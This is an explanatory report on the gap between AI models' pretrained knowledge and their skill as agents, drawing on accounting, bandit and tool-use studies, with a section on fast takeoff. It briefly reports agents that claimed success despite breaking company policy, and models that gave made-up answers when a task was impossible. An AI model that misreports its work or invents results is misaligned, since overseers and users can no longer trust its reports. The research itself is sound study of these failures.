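# From pretrained knowledge to skilled action in AI models, and what the gap means for fast capability jumps

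## What pretraining provides and what acting requires

A large language model is a program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on an enormous collection of text. In doing so, it learns a great deal about accounting, chemistry, programming and most other subjects that people write about, before it has operated any software or machine. An AI agent is a large language model that takes actions, such as opening files, running programs and filling in forms, and receives the results.

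Knowing a subject from text does not by itself make a model good at the work. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four professional exams for accountants, auditors and tax agents. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) cite that result and describe a harder test, in which they gave nine much newer models 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten simulated companies, each frozen at the end of a month. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right on all eight attempts. These figures probably understate how well models do ordinary bookkeeping, because the team selected tasks on which three leading models had scored badly. Scores have also risen since. On its public page, *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, Mercor, the company behind the test, reports a top score of 71.5% on a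 smaller set of 100 tasks, but says the best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

### How a model learns, and when

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually followed more probable. It does this by minimising the sum over all positions t of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Predicting the last line of a worked example on depreciation is much easier for a model that can compute depreciation, and in this way the model gains knowledge of many subjects from a single objective that isn't specific to any of them.

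During pretraining, a model's predictions have no effect on its later input, because the next token always comes from the document. The model learns from many accounts of people operating software, including their mistakes and how they fixed them, but it never encounters the results of its own mistakes, such as a changed screen or a rejected entry.

Post-training supplies some of this. Developers train the same weights further on demonstrations, which the model learns to imitate, or on rewards. In training on rewards, the model attempts a task, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Current models get a good deal of practice on coding and computer tasks in this phase, so they have some experience of acting before they are deployed.

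A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, but the model can still adapt to whatever is in its current input (its context), which researchers call in-context learning. GPT-4's exam average depended on it, since the prompt contained ten worked examples. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in the field towards this kind of learning at the time of use. In-context learning is fast and needs no retraining, but it lasts only as long as the text stays in the input.

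### The agent loop

A model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a harness, which is ordinary software that passes the model observations, carries out the actions it chooses and manages its memory. Van Duijn and colleagues write this as agentic LLM = LLM + harness.

At each step t of the loop, the model receives the history so far, (task, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. It then produces the next action aₜ, such as a command to open a spreadsheet. The harness executes the command and adds the result to the history as oₜ₊₁. In the basic harness that Benchek and colleagues used, the run ends when the model sends a message that contains no command, which counts as its final answer. That harness also caps each run at 500 steps and 5 million tokens.

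One of their published runs illustrates the loop. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had to check whether a law firm had put the costs it paid on clients' behalf into the right accounts. It listed the files, read five tabs of a ledger workbook, filtered the general ledger for one client's case, and wrote a short script to search for similar bills. It answered on turn 19, after 41 tool calls, and met 11 of the 24 criteria. It missed the error that the accountants had planted. The firm had booked $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense when they belonged in the account for client advances. The model found the bills but did not open the document that authorised the firm to recover those fees, and it then took the zero balance in the advances account as a sign that nothing needed correcting.

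Length alone makes such work harder than an exam. If each of 41 steps had an independent 98% chance of being right, and no error could be repaired, the whole run would succeed about 44% of the time. Real agents can repair errors, but only those that show up in the results.

### One wrong entry, five causes

Suppose a company asks a model that knows accounting to close its books for March in a ledger program the model has never used. Closing the books means recording everything that belongs to the month, checking the records against bank statements and other documents, correcting any discrepancies, and locking the month against further changes. On 1 March the company paid $12,000 for a year's insurance. Only $1,000 of that is a March expense; the rest is an asset that shrinks by $1,000 a month. But the model records all $12,000 as a March expense. This error could have five different causes,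 each with its own remedy.

| Cause | How it produces the wrong entry | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge is absent | The model has not learned that a business spreads a prepaid cost over the months it covers | More training |
| The knowledge does not govern the action | The model explains the rule correctly when someone asks, then books the whole sum anyway | Elicitation: better prompts, a better harness or light training that brings out an ability already there |
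| The interface is misread or its rules are unknown | The model ticks "recognise" to spread the cost; in this program that option books everything at once | Documentation, or exploration in a test copy |
| The facts exist only in that workplace | The invoice shows an amount and no dates; the dates are in a policy document that the model cannot reach | Access |
| Lessons are lost between sessions | In February the model found out that this insurer bills a year ahead, and nothing from that session reaches it in March | Memory |

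Missing knowledge is the easiest cause of failure to test for, because evaluators can ask the model the question outside the task. The exam results suggest that it seldom explains failures on textbook accounting, though it may well explain failures on obscure or recently changed rules. *BizCompass*, a benchmark for business reasoning, separately tests knowledge of finance, economics, statistics and operations management, and the application of that knowledge in the roles of analyst, trader and consultant.

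Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) give an example of the knowing-doing gap, in which a model has the relevant knowledge but acts against it. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, they gave agents tasks in Odoo, a program businesses use to manage sales, stock, purchasing and personnel. One agent was told to order only from American vendors. It understood the rule, and the database had a field for each vendor's country, but it wrote a filter that accepted vendors with "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst" in their names. Benchek and colleagues found a related lapse in 7 of the 74 low-scoring runs they classified, in which the model derived a correct intermediate result and later dropped or contradicted it. They also tried a purpose-built harness with checks on tool calls and helper agents, but it raised the average score by only 1.2 percentage points. This is weak evidence against elicitation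 in general, because the harness mainly guarded against faulty tool calls and poor context management, which did not cause most of the failures.

A model that has trouble with an interface can appear to have poor judgment. Ivanov and colleagues gave their agents a command line, database credentials and rough examples of five of Odoo's data types, but no full documentation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, still scored above 80% on ten easy scenarios. GPT-5, from the same year, often wrote business plans that were at least as good, but it scored lower because it made more mistakes in the commands meant to carry them out. In the accounting test, by contrast, none of the 74 classified failures involved tool use. That test gave the models 91 ready-made tools, which removed much of the difficulty of using an unfamiliar program.

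Exploration can teach an agent how to operate a system long before it teaches the agent what the company wants done there. In the Odoo study, a misspelt field name produced an immediate error message, but a breach of company policy produced none, and the agents almost always reported success. The imagined ledger program would likewise reject an entry whose debits and credits did not match, but accept $12,000 of insurance in the wrong month.

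Pretraining cannot supply facts that exist only inside one company, and some tests do not require models to find them. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from the data company Databricks, makes this criticism of GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable work. GDPval's tasks include the full context in the prompt, with fewer than two documents on average. A task in the accounting test requires 7.5 files on average, and the model has to locate them. Models need access to such facts, but access is not enough. The document behind the $23,500 error was available throughout the run. In the Odoo study, one agent had to write off water-damaged circuit boards, which were in the warehouse with the rest of the stock. It assumed that such boards must be in a fridge, searched for a storage location of that name, found none, and concluded that someone had already thrown them away.

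Most of these results do not show the effect of a model losing what it learned from earlier work. Benchek and colleagues ran every task eight times, each time from a fresh start, and left out the self-learning features that a commercial accounting agent might have. A bookkeeper's tenth month-end at the same firm is usually much easier than the first, but this kind of test cannot detect whether an agent's would be.

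We do not know how failures divide among the five causes, even for accounting. Benchek and colleagues attributed 59% to 79% of the classified failures of each of the three best models to reasoning. Writing in January about a broader test of professional tasks, Mercor (2026) had blamed many failures on ambiguity, files not found and context lost over a long workflow, and had said that those agents did not lack capability. The tasks and models differed, so both accounts may be right. But "reasoning" also covers more than one of the causes. In one run, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released $15,000 of restricted money. The model may not have known what counts as authorisation, or it may have been able to explain the requirement if asked but failed to apply it. The label does not distinguish between these possibilities, which call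 for different remedies. To find out which is right, one would have to rerun the task with a single change: asking the question separately, supplying the missing document, adding the manual, or restoring last month's notes.

### Knowing that and knowing how

Philosophers describe part of this contrast as the difference between knowing how and knowing that. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagines a chess player who memorises every rule and maxim a stronger player can teach him, can recite them all, and still plays badly. Ryle argues that applying a maxim also takes intelligence, and that if this intelligence consisted in knowing a further truth, applying that truth would require knowing another, and so on without end. He concludes that knowing how to do something cannot be reduced to knowing that certain things are true. Philosophers still dispute this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia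 of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* surveys the replies, including the view that know-how is factual knowledge held in a distinctively practical form.

The distinction fits language models poorly in one respect. For a chess player, reciting and playing are plainly different performances, but a model's explanation of the insurance rule and its command to post the insurance entry are both strings of tokens produced by the same weights. Answering an exam question is also something the model does, well or badly. Ryle would not have objected, since he counted stating judgments as an activity that people perform with or without skill. Computer code blurs the line further. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) observes that a program is a text that a machine also executes, so a model that writes out a correct procedure may have done most of the job. For models, then, the useful comparison is between performances,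 such as explaining a rule and applying it in a live ledger, and the practical question is how far training in one carries over to the other. The kind of knowledge underlying these performances is a separate debate. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, proposes the category of tacit knowledge, which a system can have without representing any explicit rule.

### Why the size of the gap matters for takeoff

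Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far greater capability. A fast takeoff would take months or less and leave companies and governments little time to react. The gap between what models know and what they can do could make takeoff faster or slower, depending on what is missing. If the missing part is small, supplying it could make a large amount of existing ability usable all at once. *The Agency Overhang*, a 2023 essay, warned that such a transition could happen within weeks or months, or even suddenly during training. If the missing part is long experience with particular programs and workplaces, progress has to wait for that experience to accumulate.

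Ryle noticed a similar difference in pace among human learners. He wrote in 1949 that we inculcate procedures and impart facts, and that "while inculcation is a gradual process, imparting is relatively sudden" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In the ledger example, a better prompt or a round of light training could reach every copy of the model on the same day, but a company has only twelve month-ends a year to learn from. Once an agent has learned, though, a developer can copy its trained weights or saved notes to a million others in an afternoon, whereas a bookkeeper cannot hand ten years of practice to a colleague. Whether copying would help depends on how much of what an agent learns from one company's ledger holds true for the next.

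## When a model knows the right action and takes another

A model that can explain the insurance rule but still books the whole $12,000 in March may need only a small repair. But the knowing-doing gap is hard to establish, because it requires showing that the model knew the right action when it took the wrong one. Researchers including Paglieri and colleagues, who built the game benchmark BALROG, described the gap in 2024 after watching models play games. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026; first released in April 2025) then measured it in a task simple enough for a program to compute the right action at every step.

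### The bandit experiment

The task is a multi-armed bandit. The prompt places the model in a room with buttons of different colours. Each button gives a random reward around a fixed average that the model doesn't know. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. In the main setting, the averages lie between 0 and 1 and individual rewards vary around them with a standard deviation of 1, so one press reveals little about a button. The model has to divide its presses between buttons that have given high rewards and buttons it knows little about.

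The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) is a standard way to do this. It gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. In the textbook form, the score of button a at step t is

UCB(a) = x̄(a) + √(2 ln t / N(a)),

where x̄(a) is the average reward from that button so far and N(a) is the number of times the player has pressed it. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks with every press. An untried button has an infinite score, so the rule tries every button once before it repeats any.

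Schmied and colleagues include a five-button game in their training examples that is easy to follow by hand. It uses a simpler bonus, √(1/N(a)).

| Button | Score after 3 presses | Score after 10 presses |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | −1.91 + 1 = −0.91 | −1.91 + 1 = −0.91 |
| Green | 1.41 + 1 = 2.41 | 0.54 + 0.50 = 1.04 (4 presses) |
| Red | 0.45 + 1 = 1.45 | 1.13 + 0.58 = 1.71 (3 presses) |
| Yellow | untried: infinite | −1.03 + 1 = −0.03 |
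| Orange | untried: infinite | −1.20 + 1 = −0.20 |
| UCB presses | yellow | red |

After three presses, green looks best, but the rule selects yellow next. By the tenth press, green's average has fallen to 0.54 and the rule ranks red above green. A player who looked only at averages would still prefer green, which has averaged 0.54 over four presses, to red, which scored 0.45 on its single press.

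The researchers gave this task to Gemma 2 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights that Google released in 2024. They prompted it to write down the UCB rule, compute the scores and choose accordingly. It played 64 games of 50 steps each. To score "knowing", the researchers recomputed the true scores at each step and checked whether the model's working ranked the same button highest. They did not require the numbers to match, because the model was poor at logarithms and square roots. To score "doing", they classed each press as optimal if it went to the button with the highest true score, greedy if it went to the highest-scoring button among those already tried, and "other" otherwise. A press that met both the optimal and greedy definitions counted as optimal.

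Schmied and colleagues report that 87% of the rationales were correct, and that the model took the greedy action in 64% of the cases with a correct rationale. They also give 58% for greedy actions and 21% for optimal ones, but these are percentages of all decisions. A correct rationale was followed by a greedy action in 58.1% of all decisions, an optimal action in 21.6%, and some other action in 10.6%. These add up to 90.3%, a little more than the 87% in the text. Dividing by that total, the model was greedy about 64% of the time and optimal about 24% of the time when its rationale was correct.

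The scoring also means that a greedy error can only happen while at least one button is untried. Once a player has tried every button, the best of the tried buttons is the best of all, and pressing it counts as optimal. So in every greedy error, the model could have found the right choice without arithmetic, by noticing a button with no presses. In its working, the model identified such a button as the one to press, but then pressed one it had already tried.

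### Greediness and frequency bias

The model also preferred familiar buttons when it did not have to follow UCB. With ten buttons, the 27-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight models had tried only 65% of them after 50 presses, and the 2-billion version only 40%. They did most of this exploring in the first ten steps. When the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, all three tried about 25%. With twenty buttons, the larger models left 55% untried. When Schmied and colleagues replaced the colours with numbers in the 2025 version of the study, the largest model's coverage of ten options rose to almost 90%, a change too large for a general inability to explore to explain.

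Frequency bias is a cruder failure, in which a model repeats whatever action appears most often in its context, even when another has earned higher rewards. In tests using histories where one button appeared up to 100 times in a row, the 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, and the 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time. The larger model showed little of this bias but was still greedy.

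Greedy play can be a reasonable way to earn reward. With twenty buttons whose averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, trying each once earns about 9 points less than pressing the best button twenty times, and a game of 50 presses leaves little time to make up the difference. The two larger Gemma models lost less reward than UCB in this setting, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the short game. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen et al. (2026) found that agents trained to imitate UCB came to outperform it by exploring less. The bandit result still shows that the model broke a rule it had been told to follow and had just applied correctly in writing.

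### What reinforcement learning changed

The researchers next trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning. Each model wrote out its reasoning, pressed a button and received a reward, and 30,000 updates made the reasoning and presses that earned high rewards more likely. Both models then lost less reward on bandits they had not seen in training. The share of the ten buttons that the 2-billion-parameter model tried rose by 12 percentage points. When the history contained few repetitions, this model chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%, but it still chose that button often after many repetitions.

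Giving the model an extra point for pressing an untried button helped more, raising coverage from 50% to 70%. Direct imitation worked best. Models trained on 32,000 games played by the UCB rule performed about as well as UCB itself. Written reasoning mattered for reinforcement learning in particular. Without it, the trained 2-billion-parameter model barely matched the untrained model with reasoning. Training also raised the model's average result at noughts and crosses against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. The model reached only 0.45 when the prompt did not list the legal moves.

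These gains are in exploration and reward. The team compared rationales with actions in the 27-billion-parameter model, which it did not train, and trained the two smaller models. Its main results therefore do not show how often a trained model still acts against a correct calculation.

### Was the knowledge available for action?

A correct explanation alone is weak evidence that a model knows the right action. The UCB formula appears in many textbooks, and a model could recite it as Ryle's chess player recites maxims. The bandit test also required the model to apply the rule to the history it was given and work out which button to press. A short script that read the model's scores and pressed the highest one would have made the optimal choice in about 90% of the recorded decisions, whereas the model did so in about 22%. The script would probably do worse than 90% in live play, because it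 would soon have tried every button, and choices after that depend on arithmetic that the model does badly.

The team also tested a version in which the software made the model press every button once at the start. In the 2025 results, Gemma 2 27B then performed nearly as well as UCB. So the model could use reward information well when it had it, and most of its loss without the forced presses came from never trying some of the buttons.

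Some writers use the term more loosely. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* applies it to a model that writes a correct algorithm but makes mistakes when it executes the steps itself, and recommends running the algorithm in an ordinary program interpreter instead. That failure is a lack of skill at step-by-step calculation, whereas in the bandit task the model had already finished the calculation, usually correctly, when it chose.

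In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions, ten times each without tools. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed a question even once. They then offered the models a calculator for the arithmetic problems and a search tool for the factual questions. Depending on the model, decisions about whether to call a tool didn't match the need for one in 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Llama-3.2-3B failed to call a calculator it needed in 39.0% of the arithmetic problems, while Qwen3-8B called one it didn't need in 38.2%, though an unneeded call is often a sensible precaution.

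To find out what the models had recognised, the team trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read the numbers inside a network, to predict whether a tool was necessary. In the two models the team traced case by case, most disagreements occurred when the probe was right and the model acted against it. The team then used the probe to force or block tool calls, which cut Qwen3-8B's disagreements from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions.

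This shows that the network contained information good enough for a better decision, but it is weaker evidence that the model could have used that information. The researchers trained the probe on their own labels, and on arithmetic it may partly detect how long and complicated the sum is. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such surface features make the need for a tool easier to detect in arithmetic than in factual questions.

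Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this difference directly in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. Probes estimated the model's belief about its position, and a second procedure inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move under that belief minus the expected value of the move the model made. It averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning. However, the inferred values are unreliable, since they predicted only 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent improvement may come from the inferred values fitting the moves better after reasoning.

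Their interventions are more informative. When the team inserted reasoning text from a different decision, the model's next move followed the inserted text. Editing internal activations that the probes could read well affected the move much less. So a probe can find information that has little influence on what the model does.

### Misreading, combining and planning

An agent may also fail because it has misread its situation, which from outside looks like a knowing-doing gap. To separate the two, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, asked systems for the next action and, separately, for facts about the same situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded, what the agent was carrying, and whether a policy allowed a certain step. They tested seventeen fast systems, which pick from a list of options without writing any reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol,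 which reasons first. The six most accurate fast systems and the reasoning model each had every fact right in most of the situations where they chose a wrong action. Fourteen of the fast systems all failed in this way on the same 141 situations, so the errors are not random.

A system can answer every question correctly and still not know enough to choose the right action. Suppose an agent holding a dirty mug has to wash it, but the questions cover only what it is holding and whether its last action worked. The correct answers are the same whether the sink is on the left or the right, so they don't determine where the agent should go. Li and colleagues test for this by grouping all situations that share the same correct answers. The questions are sufficient only if each group has at least one action that is right in all its situations.

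They then generated situations that pass the test. Models that got every fact right, and chose perfectly when they saw only the facts, scored 20 to 45 percentage points lower when they had to extract the facts and choose in one step. Showing them their own answers about the facts recovered 15 to 28 points. A program that combined those answers by rule chose correctly 96% to 100% of the time. This is good evidence that the knowledge was usable, because the models supplied the facts themselves and could apply the rule when they saw the facts alone.

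In more realistic situations, however, supplying the correct facts added at most 7 points for all but two systems. In a simulated household, one of the fast systems gained 16 points when the researchers told it the next sub-goal, but at most 5 when they gave it any set of facts. It had understood the scene but lacked knowledge of a step in the plan. Other cases, in which the researchers changed a written policy, were more like the insurance example. The systems read the change correctly but acted on it in only 22% to 72% of cases.

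*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) makes a similar separation in a longer task. A model manages an importer's stock for 26 weeks while six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and a supplier's health, change in the background. Each week it sees noisy symptoms, places an order and must write down what it thinks is happening. Its skill score compares its costs with those of two reference policies. The policy that scores 0 ignores the symptoms and orders up to a fixed stock level. The policy that scores 1 sees the same symptoms as the model, estimates the hidden conditions by Bayes' rule and chooses the order that looks cheapest over about 200 simulated futures.

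Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each played fifty games. All four identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, yet their skill scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. The two that did worse than the policy that ignored the symptoms had named the problems slightly faster than the other two. They also ran out of stock less often than the other two in weeks they had diagnosed correctly. Their records suggest they overspent on protection. For example, flying in 20 units costs $300. That saves $400 in penalties if the company would otherwise have missed 20 sales, and nothing if the ship arrives in time.

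It is less clear that these models knew the right action. A manager can identify a congested port without knowing how much to order. In some of the games, stopping orders until the port clears is the intuitive response, but it is expensive because goods ordered during the congestion arrive just as it ends. A model that diagnoses the congestion and stops ordering may be acting on what it believes. The reference policy also uses the true probabilities behind the simulation, while the models receive only a verbal description. *STOCKTAKE* therefore shows that good diagnosis is not enough for good control, but part of the shortfall may come from not knowing how to respond.

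### Small models and frontier models

The original bandit figures come from small models released in 2024. Schmied and colleagues found similar greediness in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, also from 2024, and left frontier models to future work. None of the later studies above repeats their comparison of rationales and actions on a frontier model, so it is unknown how often such a model would work out the right button but press a different one.

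Li and colleagues provide the best available comparison across models, although they measured knowledge of facts rather than knowledge of the right action.

| Model | Wrong actions when every fact was right | Share of all wrong actions made with every fact right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.4% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 17.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.5% | 85.2% |

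The two columns move in opposite directions. Stronger models are less likely to take the wrong action after reading a situation correctly, but they misread situations so rarely that these failures make up most of their remaining errors. The second column alone therefore makes the gap appear to grow with ability. Ability is also not the only difference between the models, since GPT-6.1 Sol reasons before it answers and the other three had their reasoning switched off.

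Reasoning seems to account for some of the difference. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-235B on tasks that all require a tool. It takes the share of cases in which a model correctly judges that it needs a tool but acts wrongly, and subtracts the share in which it judges wrongly but acts correctly. The result was 42.6 percentage points for the ordinary version and 2.0 for the version that reasons first. The lower figure could mean that both kinds of mismatch were rare, or that they were about equally common. Gemma 2 also wrote out its reasoning but often didn't follow it, so writing out the reasoning is not enough.

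Small models can also fail this way in ordinary work. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that correctly identify which section of a scientific paper holds an answer and then repeat the same search elsewhere. To address this, the team trained models of 3 and 7 billion weights to draft a plan before acting, with separate rewards for the plan and the result.

Newer models can also fail after a correct plan because they make a mistake after carrying it out. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests agents in simulated copies of real laboratories and has them write a plan before each run. Agents earned 87% of the available score on decisions that the plan stated in full, against 62% on decisions it did not mention. In 11 cases the agent stated the right decision in full and still lost the score. In 9 of these, it carried out the decision as planned but then misread its own results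 or made a mistake in writing the report.

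## Using a new tool or application from its description

The models in the bandit game knew which buttons they could press, but an agent that opens an unfamiliar ledger program first has to find out what it can do there. Usually a developer has written a description of the program, which the model reads when it needs the tool. This is a form of in-context learning, and a model that did it perfectly could operate any documented program the first time it used it. Later sections cover the further difficulties of undocumented programs and physical tools.

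### Writing a call and reading the reply

Before the task begins, the harness adds a list of tools to the model's context, with each tool's name, a sentence on what it does, and the name and type of every input. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, usually in JSON, a text format that pairs labels with values. When the harness detects the marker that ends a request, it pauses the model, runs the tool with those inputs and returns the result.

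In an example from Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), a user has the phone number 00001433 and wants to locate the place it belongs to. None of the tools turns a phone number into a location, but one finds a place's name from its number. The model writes `{"tool": "caller_id_lookup", "args": {"tel": "00001433"}}` and the harness returns `{"name": "sqtdfxvz"}`. The name is gibberish because the researchers scrambled their database to stop the model from answering from memory. The model then passes the name to a second tool, which returns the coordinates.

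*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026) represents a tool's response as oₜ ~ T(· | uₜ), meaning that the observation oₜ is drawn from a distribution that depends on the action uₜ. A tool's description briefly summarizes that distribution. If the description is out of date or omits something, such as what the tool returns when it fails, the model can learn the tool's actual behavior only from its responses.

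Early systems learned to use specific tools during training. Toolformer, which Schick and colleagues published in 2023, learned to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It inserted trial calls into ordinary text and trained on those that made the following words easier to predict. The same year, Hsieh and colleagues showed that language models could use tools by reading the tools' documentation, without worked examples.

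### How researchers test transfer to new tools

A model that uses a tool correctly may be relying on the tool's description or on practice with a very similar tool in training. To tell these apart, researchers change the tools between training and testing. They can test on tools that were not used in training, replace informative names with random strings, change what a tool does while keeping its familiar name, or change the format of its output.

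Lv and colleagues made many such changes in a study they call OpenAgent. They built a sandbox with twelve tools for looking up places in Beijing, measuring distances and finding ticket prices, and wrote tasks that take one to six steps. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024 with 7 billion weights, on a set of 6,050 samples. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates correct runs, and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for correct formatting. On 880 test samples that used the same tools but different places, the untrained model answered 29% correctly, the supervised model about 82%, and the reinforcement-trained model about 91%.

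The researchers then changed the test in four tiers. The perception tier tests whether a model understands the request and the tool list, and the interaction tier tests how it responds to what the tools return. The reasoning tier tests whether it can combine tools under new rules. The internalisation tier tests whether it can recognise impossible tasks and apply a method to a new subject. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the fully trained models. Where the researchers changed two or three tools in turn, the table gives the average, except in the multiplier row, which covers only the adult-ticket tool.

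| Tier | Change at test time | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | No change | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Perception | Request reworded or made vaguer | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Perception | Request surrounded by irrelevant text | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Perception | Different label for the inputs in a call | 81.6 | 92.4 |
| Perception | Tool's name replaced by a synonym | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Perception | Tool's name replaced by a random string | 65.2 | 86.0 |
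| Perception | Name kept, but its old use forbidden | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Interaction | Replies in plain text instead of JSON | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Interaction | Tool returns an error; another tool would work | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| Interaction | Tool returns nothing; another tool would work | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Interaction | Error message names the tool to use instead | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Interaction | Error message gives the new valid input | 57.6 | 83.7 |
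| Reasoning | Price multiplier changed from 0.5 to 0.1 | 68.9 | 92.3 |
| Reasoning | One new tool does the work of two | 81.0 | 90.2 |
| Reasoning | Order in which tools depend on each other reversed | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Internalisation | Places replaced by medical facilities | 59.2 | 87.8 |

Both models handled changes of format well. The supervised model did much worse when a tool's name no longer matched its function. Lv and colleagues conclude that it had tied its behaviour to names, while the reinforcement-trained model had learned to use descriptions. However, the reinforcement-trained model was more affected by irrelevant chatter around the request, losing 30 percentage points compared with the supervised model's 7.

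### A familiar tool with a new rule

The tool for adult tickets returns a discounted price, and its description gives that price as a fraction of the original. In training the fraction was 0.5. At test time the tool's name and inputs stayed the same, but the description and the tool used 0.1. If a user asks for the original price and the tool returns 18.8, the answer is 18.8 / 0.5 = 37.6 under the old rule and 18.8 / 0.1 = 188 under the new one.

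The reinforcement-trained model's score did not drop after this change, while the supervised model's fell by 13 points overall. Only about a third of the samples concern ticket prices, so the supervised model's drop on the tasks that needed the multiplier must have been at least about three times as large.

In one published failure, the supervised model received 18.8, noted that the discount was now 0.1, wrote out 18.8 / 0.1, and gave the result as 94. That is the answer for a multiplier of 0.2, which the children's ticket tool had used in training, although Lv and colleagues attribute the error to a remembered multiplier of 0.5. Unless the model made an arithmetic slip, it repeated the new rule correctly and then calculated with an old one. This would be another example of the knowing-doing gap, in a task meant to test transfer.

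The researchers also set a trap by keeping a tool's name, changing its description to rule out the old use, and adding a new tool for that use. In one run, the description limited the distance tool to returning a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai for connection tests. The model entered those two cities' coordinates and gave the result as its answer, although the user had asked about other places.

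### Errors, reversals and impossible tasks

The two models differed most in how they handled error messages that contained instructions. In one case, the distance tool returned an error message that it now required mode 3. The reinforcement-trained model repeated its call with mode 3, while the supervised model made up an explanation of what mode 3 meant and called an unrelated tool. When an error message named a replacement tool, the reinforcement-trained model lost no more than the 2 points it lost when the researchers only added a spare tool to the list.

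It did much worse when it had to work out the remedy itself. Its accuracy fell to 67.7% when the message only reported that the tool was unavailable, and to 62.5% when the tool returned nothing. Both models did badly when the researchers reversed the dependencies between tools, so that a tool that used to come first now needed the output of one that used to follow it. The descriptions gave the new order, but both models often followed the old one.

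Some tasks were impossible to solve because a necessary tool had failed and nothing could replace it. The supervised model refused to answer in only 0.2% of these cases and made up a result in the rest. The reinforcement-trained model usually detected the failure but often still gave a made-up answer, such as an assumed distance of 10,000 metres. Every task in its training had a correct answer, so refusing had never earned a reward.

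Lv and colleagues also argue that models become more fragile as training goes on. In some tests, only the loss relative to the unchanged test grew. When the distance tool became a trap, the reinforcement-trained model lost 8% of its normal accuracy early in training and 25% at the end, but its accuracy in the trap test rose from 49.9% to 68.2%. In other tests, accuracy itself fell. The supervised model correctly answered 84.7% of requests surrounded by irrelevant text after 200 training steps, but 75.2% after 800. When an error message gave a new valid input for the distance tool, the reinforcement-trained model's accuracy fell from 78.5% after 160 steps to 68.5% after 280.

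### What a small model in a sandbox can show

Researchers can change one thing at a time in a sandbox, which helps them find causes. The same kinds of failure also appeared outside the sandbox, when Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service and retrained both models.

The study is much weaker evidence of how often a frontier model would fail. The researchers gave a small model the equivalent of months of practice with only twelve tools, which encourages memorisation. Developers of frontier models can train on far more varied tools, which makes memorising any one of them less useful. Lv and colleagues did not test a frontier model with the same changes, so the size of its performance drop is unknown.

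Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at frontier models more directly in *ToolCompass*. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated applications modelled on services such as Amazon and Spotify. They set some applications aside as unseen and trained small models on the others. Of the test tasks, 168 needed only seen tools and 417 needed at least one unseen tool. They also ran several frontier models without further training, giving them the tools' descriptions in the prompt. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, completed 70.2% of the tasks that needed only seen tools and 63.1% of those that needed an unseen one. Claude Opus 4.8, released a month later, completed 70.8% and 58.5%.

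These models can do a lot with tools they know from a description. Their scores on the second group are lower probably because that group is harder. The lower scores do not measure a failure to transfer, since Fang and colleagues trained neither model on the first group's tools. Outsiders also cannot tell which tools are new to a frontier model. Fang and colleagues suspect that some of these models had already trained on related applications.

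### Training that carries over to new tools

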